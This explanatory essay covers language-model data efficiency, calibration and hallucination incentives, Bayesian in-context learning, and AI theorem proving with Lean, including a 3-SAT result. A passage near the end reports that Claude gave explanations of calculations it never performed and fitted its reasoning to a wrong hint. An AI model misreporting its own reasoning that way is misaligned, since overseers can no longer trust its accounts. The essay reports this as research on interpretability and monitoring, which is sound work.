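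In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, 76 per cent of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. They answered before most of the recent growth in time horizons. The term "current approaches" was also vague, since developers had only just begun to use reinforcement learning on checkable answers at scale. More recently, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

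### What evolution supplied

Defenders of scaling reply that a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Frank lists inborn knowledge of objects, agents and events as one possible reason children need so little data. On this view, pretraining has to supply what people get from both evolution and childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

The size of the genome limits how much information evolution can have supplied. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, which is less than a gigabyte. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,800 times as much. Genes can't contain anything like a trained network of that size, though they can contain good instructions for growing a brain and for learning. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for the characters in Omniglot.

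Some early learning may need little inborn knowledge. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* describes a network trained on a small part of one child's experience, 61 hours of video and speech from a head-mounted camera. The network could often match a word to the right picture. But learning to name a ball is far easier than learning grammar.

Evolution therefore explains part of the gap, but accepting this explanation means conceding much of what critics say. If people inherit a better way to learn, developers still have to find one or make up for its absence with data. Adam Marblestone, formerly of DeepMind, adds that people may be better only at learning what matters in human life, such as recognising faces. Such inherited shortcuts would help little in predicting how a protein folds.

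### Learning from the prompt

Another reply is that scaled models since GPT-3 have been able to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. This is the fairest comparison with an adult learning a new game, because the adult also draws on years of earlier experience. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 suggests that the best models now learn some unfamiliar games in nearly as few actions as people do.

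But models need a great deal of data before they can learn this way. Charpentier and colleagues could not get it to work reliably in BabyLM models, and they cite a finding that the mechanism behind it forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child who heard a million words a month would need more than 150 years to reach even the lower figure. Better training might reduce the amount of data needed. That would be a good target for BabyLM, since a model that could learn new tasks from its prompt after training on 100 million words would remove one of the clearest differences between models and children.

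A model also loses what it learns from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves the text or trains the model on it. A new employee's early mistakes can improve years of later work, while a model that keeps its lessons as notes has to reread them and can fit only a limited number in its prompt.

### Paying once for every copy

Each person has to learn to read separately, but a developer can train a model once and copy it. If 100 million people use a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, that is 330,000 tokens per user, or about 250,000 words. A child in a talkative home hears that many words in just over a week. Spreading the training across users is a convincing reply to concerns about its cost, and it explains why companies have been willing to train so wastefully.

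Sharing the cost of training a large model among many users works only where the data exist. A factory with 40 records of a rare breakdown can't get more records by sharing that cost, and if each firm's machines fail in their own way, what a model learns from one firm may be useless at another. Simulations and practice problems with checkable answers can sometimes make up for the missing data, if someone understands the machine well enough to build them.

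## Do large language models handle uncertainty correctly?

A model working from scarce data, such as the factory's 40 breakdown records, will sometimes be wrong, so its users need to know how far to trust each answer. Language models output probabilities of words. Pretraining makes these good estimates of how a text will continue, but they are only a partial guide to what is true, and later training can distort them. Models also update their probabilities on new evidence less consistently than Bayes' rule requires, though training can make them much more consistent.

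### Three possible next words

Suppose that in a collection of weather diaries, "cold" follows the phrase "the night was" 60 per cent of the time, "clear" 30 per cent and "warm" 10 per cent. A model with only these three tokens gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the word that came next.

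| Probabilities for cold, clear, warm | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 66.5%, 24.5%, 9% (the model) | 0.908 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% (the true frequencies) | 0.898 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% (overconfident) | 1.212 |
| 33.3% each | 1.099 |

No set of probabilities gives a lower average loss than the true frequencies. The overconfident model ranks the words correctly but has a higher average loss than a model that treats them as equally likely, because its loss is 2.5 whenever "clear" appears and 3.9 whenever "warm" does. *Everything Is Prediction* points out that the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

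Each training example raises the score of the word that occurred, in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's probability. The average change for "cold" is therefore proportional to its frequency minus its probability, 0.6 − 0.665 = −0.065, so its score falls a little. The average change is zero for every word only when the probabilities equal the frequencies.

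### Uncertain words and uncertain facts

A model that gives "freezing" a probability of 40 per cent and "icy" 35 per cent may not be uncertain about the temperature, because the two words mean much the same thing. The opposite case is more dangerous, when a single answer looks certain and the model's uncertainty shows only if someone repeats the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

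A model that predicts text very well can still repeat a common myth, because the text contains the myth. To measure a model's uncertainty about facts, researchers often ask it a multiple-choice question and read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. Each token stands for a claim, so researchers can compare its probability with how often claims given that probability are true.

### Calibration before and after later training

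A model is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers it rates at 80 per cent are right. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce a form of calibration. One could take all the responses whose probability is above some level, multiply their probabilities by the same factor, and rescale all probabilities so they still add up to 1. If the model had given this group too much probability, a factor slightly below 1 would reduce the loss, and if it had given too little, a factor slightly above 1 would. Training should already have made such a simple improvement, so the group's total must be roughly right.

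OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4 show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. This can happen when the training rewards right answers. If answer B is right 60 per cent of the time and answer C 40 per cent, a model that draws its answers with those probabilities is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time, while one that always picks B is right 60 per cent. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability for B towards 100 per cent, although the evidence for B hasn't changed. Human ratings can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings pick up this preference.

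GPT-4's chart is a poor guide to the calibration of newer models, which go through much more reinforcement learning. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured whether models express doubt in words when nobody asks them to. The models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 per cent of the time and unhedged answers 40 per cent, so a hedge was a weak warning. Some questions left out information needed to answer them, such as which person or place they were about. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to these questions mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. The test covers only wording, and a model's token probabilities might separate right from wrong answers better than its phrasing does.

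### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace confident falsehoods to both stages of training. Pretraining causes some of them because certain facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

Their main result compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a set probability. Then, roughly,

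share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × error rate on the test

The exact version subtracts two terms, which are small if the model is well calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber right ones. For a birthday that never appeared in training, the model can only guess on the test, so its error rate is about one half. The formula then implies that nearly every such birthday it generates will be false, which is correct, since 364 of the 365 dates are wrong.

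Alan Turing devised a method that can estimate the number of such gaps. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20 per cent. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

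None of this makes false answers inevitable, because a program could answer what it can from a list of known facts and a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't teach models to do this because the usual tests penalise it. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

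"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question, awarding 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. At 95 per cent confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so the model should answer. At 80 per cent, it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. This account of the incentives is convincing, but only an experiment could show how much less models would guess if developers adopted the new scores.

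### When the answer is certain but improbable

Missing facts can't explain every error. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered two or three. The correct answer, one, is certain, and probability should play no part in it.

Because large language models learn by predicting text, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that their accuracy would depend on how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, even on tasks with a fixed answer. It expected the probability of the question to matter too, but less. One task was decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13 per cent when it was an improbable one, although the rule was equally simple in both cases.

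The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, explains the effect with the kind of product that Jelinek's speech recognisers maximised, in this case

P(coded message | answer) · P(answer)

With a shift of 13 letters, "sold" becomes "fbyq" and "cold" becomes "pbyq". If the coded word is "fbyq", the first factor should be zero for "cold", and the second factor shouldn't matter. But suppose the model's estimates of the first factor are slightly off: 0.95 for "sold" and 0.01 for "cold". After "the night was", "cold" might be a thousand times as probable as "sold". Multiplying the two factors then gives a ratio of 10 to 0.95 in favor of "cold", so the model gives "cold" a probability of 91 per cent.

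Models that reason at length before answering do better, but the early ones were still less accurate when the correct answer was improbable. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on shift ciphers and found that its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The model also used more tokens on the improbable ones. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and found the single D. Both models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the 47 per cent figure does not indicate today's accuracy. Reasoning in small steps plausibly helps because each step is easy enough for the first factor to be almost exact.

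### Examples in a prompt as evidence

In Bayesian terms, a prompt is evidence about what kind of text it comes from. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to explain how models learn a task from a few examples. In the paper's example, the prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. The model has to infer that the list is about nationality and continue with "Polish".

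Suppose that, before any examples, a list like this has a 10 per cent chance of being about nationality and a 90 per cent chance of being about occupation, and that "German" is 20 times as probable in a nationality list as in an occupation list. One example raises the chance of nationality to 69 per cent, and a second, equally strong example raises it to 98 per cent. To make this update, the model only has to predict each word well from the words before it, which is what pretraining rewards.

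Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples a model would predict as well as possible in this way, even though a real biography rarely jumps from Einstein to Gandhi. The proof assumes that each example carries enough information about the task to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, that the model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, and that a hidden Markov model produced each document. It therefore shows how learning from a prompt could arise, but not whether real language models learn this way. In their experiments on artificial text, the order of the examples affected accuracy. This fits the theory poorly, because order should not matter to a model that treats examples as interchangeable evidence.

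### A test with invented data

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested real models using a simple principle: nobody can learn anything about the world from data they have made up. The gardener with frost on four of five nights had a forecast of 71 per cent for the next one. If she invents a sixth night, it will have frost with probability 5/7, which would raise her forecast to 75 per cent, and no frost with probability 2/7, which would lower it to 62.5 per cent. The average is

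5/7 × 0.75 + 2/7 × 0.625 = 0.714

which is where she started. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian forecast for interchangeable observations has it.

Falck and colleagues gave several models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the results of 50 tosses of a possibly biased coin and had them continue the series. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster when they generated 25 more tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them drifted outside it when they generated 100. Almost all the models clearly failed when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

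A drug company deciding whether to stop a trial early might ask a model to simulate results for the last 50 patients. If the model's predictions drift as its simulated results are added to its input, the decision could depend on how many patients it simulates.

The result rules out exact Bayesian updating in these models, but a model that approximates it fairly well could also fail the test. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each toss, it has a 22 per cent chance of making at least one within 25 tosses and a 63 per cent chance within 100. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained to follow instructions, which Falck and colleagues suggest may explain why an older GPT-3 model did better on the coin tosses.

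### Small networks with exact answers to match

The correct probabilities for ordinary text are unknown, so it can't be used to measure how close a model comes to them. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on artificial problems whose correct probabilities are known. In one, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a different partner, and the model sees the pairs one at a time. After 16 pairs, four partners are left, so the correct forecast gives each a 25 per cent chance of being next. This is 2 bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes and each series uses a new one, so memorising codes wouldn't help.

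A transformer with 2.67 million weights matched the correct uncertainty to within 0.003 bits on average. An equally large network without the transformer's method of looking up earlier tokens was off by 1.85 bits. On a second problem, which required tracking a changing hidden state, the error was below 0.0001 bits for one transformer and 0.049 bits for another of almost the same size, so the precision depends heavily on the details of training.

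Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, made the model also work out which kind of rule it faced. With 16 numbers, half the codes were arbitrary and half were shifts, which add the same amount to every number and wrap round at the end. Any single pair fits some shift. Under an arbitrary code, a second pair fits the same shift only one time in 15, so a second fitting pair raises the chance that the rule is a shift from 50 to 94 per cent. A third raises it to 99.5 per cent. A small transformer's estimate of this chance was off by only 0.04 on average.

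The small transformer failed completely when the symbols changed meaning in every series, even though each series began with a key. Increasing the number of weights 112-fold reduced the error only from 1.28 bits to 1.17. The small transformer also failed on rules that multiply by one number and add another, even with ordinary numbers, and a model about nine times larger did no better. Dalal and colleagues didn't try all their training aids on those rules, so a better training method might still work.

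They also tested general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a related puzzle. As evidence came in, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction but were much less accurate than those of the small transformer trained for the task. GPT-4o's most probable next token was right 21 per cent of the time. When it was prompted to reason step by step, its final answers were right only 9 per cent of the time, close to chance. The samples were small and the models are no longer current, but the gap between the two scores suggests that a model's probabilities can contain evidence that its written reasoning leaves out.

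### Bayesian teaching

If a transformer can learn to update correctly, developers could train a language model to do it. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an imaginary flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the assistant has to infer how much the customer cares about each. There were 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly.

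That program's accuracy rose from 58 per cent after the first round to 81 per cent after the fifth. Human volunteers improved from 39 to 47 per cent, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45 to 51. Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion weights, stayed at 37 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight.

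Qiu and colleagues then trained copies of Gemma on booking conversations. In one set, the assistant always picked the flight the customer wanted. In the other, it picked the flights the Bayesian program recommended, many of which were wrong.

| Gemma's accuracy after the last round | No extra training | Trained on correct choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
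| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Training on the program's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, probably because nobody could work out the right answer from the evidence available in the early rounds, whereas the program's guess always follows from that evidence. The skill also carried over to hotels and real products in an online shop, which the training had not covered.

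Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined the internal activity of the two trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian program 84 per cent of the time, and the other 69 per cent. They could partly estimate the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the customer's preferences from activity in the middle layers, more accurately in the first model. Copying this activity from the first model into the second improved the second model's recommendations, though not to the first one's level. The training had therefore changed how the model represents and uses evidence, as well as which flights it recommends.

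### What an explicit model still adds

Qiu and colleagues could not readily write a Bayesian program for the online shop because shoppers can want too many different things. A learned distribution covers such cases without anyone listing the possibilities. It can also work better when people don't behave as a program assumes. When 500 real people chose flights, their choices didn't always fit their stated preferences, and models trained on a Bayesian program's guesses outperformed that program. The program rules out any preference that conflicts with a choice, so a single careless choice can permanently eliminate the person's true preferences.

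A programmer can find that assumption and change it, for example by allowing for one careless choice in twenty. Nobody can correct a language model's assumptions so directly, because they are spread over billions of weights. An explicit model also obeys the laws of probability by construction. If it treats observations as interchangeable, their order can't affect its forecast, and adding data generated from its own forecasts can't shift the forecast on average.

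It can also indicate how uncertain its forecast is, as the gardener's program did with its range for the chance of frost. A language model's probability for the word "frost" is a single number without a range. Falck and colleagues show how to recover a range by having the model continue the diary many times and measuring how much the continuations differ, but this works only if the model has the martingale property.

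The two can also work together. Qiu and colleagues had the customer ask the model to rate, from 1 to 5, how much price and the other features mattered. An ordinary program then calculated the best flight from the ratings. This was generally more accurate than asking the model for a flight directly. The method requires someone to specify how preferences lead to choices, which is easy for four features of a flight but much harder for everything a shopper might want in a shirt.

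## Does reliable reasoning still need discrete logic?

A well-calibrated model can still be unreliable over a long argument, because small chances of error add up. If each step of a proof has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, a 100-step proof is right throughout only 37 per cent of the time. If a program can check each step as the model produces it, the model has to repeat only the steps that fail, rather than start again each time a finished proof turns out to be invalid.

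| Steps in the proof | Chance that one unchecked attempt is right | Average steps written, with a check at the end | Average steps written, with a check after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 273 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 23 million | 1,010 |

These figures overstate the benefit of retrying because real failures aren't independent. A model that misunderstands step 40 may get it wrong a thousand times in a row. Steps can also be valid but useless, such as adding 1 to both sides of an equation and then subtracting it again. The checker rejects only invalid steps, so something else has to find the ones that lead to a solution.

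Discrete logic is the strictest checker available, and much of the AI mathematics of 2026 relies on it. But the evidence so far suggests that the model itself doesn't have to contain logic.

### A proof in Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, together with a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. This is a complete Lean proof that if a night is clear AND still, it is still AND clear:

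```
theorem swap (Clear Still : Prop) (h : Clear ∧ Still) : Still ∧ Clear :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line introduces two statements, assumes a proof *h* that both are true, and gives the claim after the last colon. The second line builds the proof of the claim from the two halves of *h*. Lean rejects even nearly correct proofs, however fluent they look. It would reject this one if a model wrote the halves in the other order, because `h.left` proves "clear" where the claim needs "still". The model could then read the error message and try again.

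### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known published system of this kind. Avigad describes it as reinforcement learning on top of Lean. It treats proving a theorem much as AlphaZero treated chess. Given what remains to be proved, a neural network proposes next steps and estimates how hard the rest will be. Lean carries out each proposed step and returns either the new situation or an error. A search concentrates on the most promising lines of proof. When the system completes a proof, training makes the network more likely to propose the steps that led to it.

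This method needs many problems, and people had written few in Lean. Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published the method in *Nature* in 2025, used a language model to translate about a million ordinary problems into roughly 80 million formal ones. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from proving or disproving them. For the hardest problems, the system generated variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

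AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved completely. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. However, people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some proofs took up to three days. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

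The following year's Olympiad allows a rough comparison between models with and without formal logic. An experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, and wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five. All three failed on the same problem. The results show that a model can find proofs at this level without a formal checker, but they don't show that the methods are equally good, because the companies used different models and probably very different amounts of compute. Lean could check Aristotle's proofs, whereas human graders had to read the English ones.

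### The 3-SAT result

In October 2026, learned models produced a discovery about 3-SAT, a problem in Boolean logic. The task is to meet every condition in a list, where each condition joins up to three statements, or their negations, with OR. For example, a gardener might require "peas OR beans OR NOT carrots" and also "carrots OR onions OR NOT peas". Planting only peas and onions meets both conditions. With *n* vegetables there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and this exponential growth defeated many symbolic programs.

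*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that is faster than exhaustive search. It takes about 1.618ⁿ steps, multiplied by the length of the list. For 60 statements, at a billion steps a second, it cuts the time from 37 years to about an hour. The time still grows exponentially, because each added statement multiplies it by a fixed factor.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method can escape this. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis states that there is some constant *c* above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case. The new algorithms refute it. Leaving out a factor that grows only as a power of the input's length, OpenAI's takes

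2^O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

steps, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow. The O means "at most some constant times". As *n* grows, log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*.

It shrinks extremely slowly. With a hidden constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent for 60 statements would be about 63, which is worse than exhaustive search. The new method would become faster than the 1985 method only at about 10²⁶ statements. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that OpenAI has not shown a practical replacement for the programs industry uses on such problems.

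An internal Claude model found Anthropic's version of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found its algorithm the same day. Both algorithms also solve the harder problem of counting how many choices meet all the conditions.

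Lean accepted both proofs, but it can't check whether the theorem in the file is the one people care about. If a file defined 3-SAT so that every list had only one condition, Lean would accept a proof that 3-SAT is easy. Somebody has to read the definitions, so Anthropic kept its formal statement short. Novaknown reports that AI models compared Anthropic's Lean proof with its paper, and that a volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements by hand. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper, with (log log *n*)² in place of log log *n*, but this also refutes the hypothesis.

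People have also since found ways to understand the result. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof a month later. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore and formalise ideas, but state that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own. A short proof by a different route protects better against a misread definition than running the same checker again.

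The result leaves open whether P equals NP. P = NP would require an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. Popular AI gives 2^√*n* as an example of growth that is slower than exponential but faster than any such power. For *n* = 10,000, it is about 10³⁰, while *n*³ is 10¹². The new algorithm also doesn't speed up every hard problem. Computational Complexity explains that rewriting the travelling salesman problem as 3-SAT adds so many variables that the algorithm gives no speedup.

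The most important point for the dispute about logic is that a model with learned weights produced the idea and a checker with fixed rules verified it. Other results that autumn followed the same pattern, including OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, which Lean also checked, according to Quanta Magazine.

### Must the symbols be built in?

Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit symbols, rules or search. Their supporters think a checker at the end is not enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that a mind needs variables (symbols that can stand for anything) and rules that apply to whatever a variable stands for.

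One of his examples is a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers but trains only on even ones, so the last digit of both the input and the correct output is always 0. Under the LMS rule, a weight changes in proportion to its input, so the weight from a digit that is always 0 never changes. Given 0111, the trained network answers 0110. A person notices that the task is copying and applies the rule "output *x*" to odd numbers too.

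This is a real weakness of that kind of network. It is less of a problem for a transformer, which can look up and copy any token, although nobody programmed in a rule for copying. Marcus remains wary of large claims for language models. When an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry in May 2026, he called the result impressive but advised scepticism in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*.

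Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, makes a different argument in an interview with Transformer. He compares a language model to "a very, very dense net" that always has small holes, no matter how much data or how many weights developers add. In his view, people think with a graph of concepts that they keep revising, and this is how they came up with ideas such as number and entropy. A trained model's weights are fixed, so it can only recombine what it has stored. Cao therefore wants to combine the language model with a symbolic procedure that can change its own concepts.

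An early demonstration by Cao's company doesn't settle the matter. An engineer asked its system for a sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same task and got a similar design, which looked passable to its non-expert writers. Researchers had been publishing on such lattices for decades, so either system could have drawn on existing work. The 3-SAT algorithm is a harder case for Cao. He could say that it recombines known techniques, but so do most human proofs, and if recombination can overturn a conjecture that stood for 27 years, the holes in the net matter less than he suggests.

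The main reply to both men is that models can learn to use symbolic tools without having any built in. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. On the second try, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python programs and did thousands of numerical checks. This work produced a new lower bound in the theory of the function that the hypothesis describes. The model chose what to compute and used Python to do exact arithmetic by fixed rules.

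Judgements about whether a model can reason can depend on whether it is allowed to use a tool, as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows. The player must move a stack of discs one at a time without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models which had to write out every move failed completely once there were enough discs. Marcus saw this as support for his view. Critics answered that the same models could write a short program that prints the moves. Ten discs take at least 1,023 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete them all without an error only 36 per cent of the time. Failure at this length is therefore weak evidence about whether the model understands the puzzle.

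Marcus argued in 2025 that neurosymbolic AI is vindicated because models do better when they can run code. If using such tools counts as neurosymbolic AI, he is right, and nearly every leading system is now neurosymbolic. But there is little recent evidence for the much stronger claim that designers must build variables or concept graphs into the machine.

Models can also learn a rough form of search. When researchers gave language models random 3-SAT puzzles, most did badly on the hardest ones. DeepSeek's R1 did far better than GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its written reasoning appeared to include guessing, working out the consequences, and backtracking after a contradiction. None of these models, which are now old, had a built-in search procedure.

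Reliability doesn't always require logic. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave it the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and repeated each question until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time, waiting for a lead of three votes cuts the chance of error on each move to about one in a million, even if all the wrong answers agree. This is von Neumann's method of building reliable machines from unreliable parts. It works only if the model is usually right at each step, and in this case someone had already divided the task into such steps.

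### Logic gates that learn

Logic can also come out of training rather than go in. Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced logic-gate networks in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022). Each unit receives two inputs and has to become one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of two inputs. A choice among 16 options has no slope to follow, so during training Petersen's group replaced each function with a smooth formula:

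*a* AND *b* → *ab*

*a* OR *b* → *a* + *b* − *ab*

*a* XOR *b* → *a* + *b* − 2*ab*

When the inputs are 0 or 1, these formulas give the usual truth tables. For inputs of 0.8 and 0.4, they give 0.32 for AND, 0.88 for OR and 0.56 for XOR. A unit starts as a mixture of all 16 functions. If a higher output would reduce the loss, backpropagation increases the share of functions such as OR and reduces that of functions such as AND. After training, each unit keeps only the function with the largest share, and the network becomes an ordinary Boolean circuit. One such unit can compute XOR, which a single threshold unit cannot do.

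The finished circuit is very fast because it needs no multiplication. A processor that handles 64 bits at once can compute the same gate for 64 pictures in one operation. One of these networks classified more than a million handwritten digits a second on a single processor core, and the most accurate classified about 98.5 per cent correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the 2022 networks reached only about 62 per cent. In 2024, Petersen's group raised this to 86.29 per cent with 61 million gates, by applying the same small group of gates across the whole picture. The best ordinary networks score above 99 per cent but need far more computation.

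Logic-gate networks therefore suit small devices and tasks that need very fast answers. They also support the view that continuous quantities matter mainly for learning, since the trained network runs without them. Nobody has shown that the method works for anything as large as a leading language model.

### Readable reasons

People could read symbolic programs because the rules were written by people in words they understood. MYCIN, for example, could display the rule behind a question it asked. Discrete logic alone does not make a system readable, since a circuit of 61 million gates is pure Boolean logic and nobody could follow it.

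Learned systems also produce explanations in words, but these may not describe how the system reached its answer. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers asked Claude easy questions that it could answer almost at once. Claude's explanation included a calculation, but the researchers, using their tools, found no evidence that it had taken place. When they gave Claude a hard problem with a wrong hint, it produced reasoning to fit the hint.

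Researchers had hoped to get round this by working out a network's mechanisms directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team is moving towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are progressing better, and Anthropic already uses them as a basis for monitoring its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team's account is strong evidence of how difficult the problem is, because its members have worked on it for years and would have liked to solve it.

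Anyone can verify a formal proof by running the checker, without trusting the model's account of itself or knowing what happened inside the network. But a proof can be certain and still explain very little. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls checking every step of an early manuscript as a student. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the theorist Yuen presumes that an AI proof of a theorem he had long wanted to prove is correct, partly because it has a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it.

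### Work without a checker

Most reasoning outside mathematics has no formal checker. Avigad imagines a mayor who asks an AI system to design a bridge. Engineers can check the calculations of load and cost with software they trust. No program can prove that the bridge is in the right place, because that depends on traffic in twenty years and on which residents should put up with the noise. Residents may not know what they want until they have argued about it. Anyone translating the question into formal terms would have to make these judgements, and the checker would then accept them as assumptions.

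Weaker checks can still help. Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten of the wrong steps in an argument and never rejects a right one. If the model gets 1 per cent of steps wrong and retries each rejected step, the chance that all 100 steps are right rises from 37 to 90 per cent. For 1,000 steps it is only 36 per cent. A second language model can play the reviewer, but it will catch far fewer than nine in ten if it learned from the same text and shares the first model's misconceptions. When the question is where to put the bridge, nobody can measure how many errors the reviewer catches, because the residents don't agree on what counts as an error.
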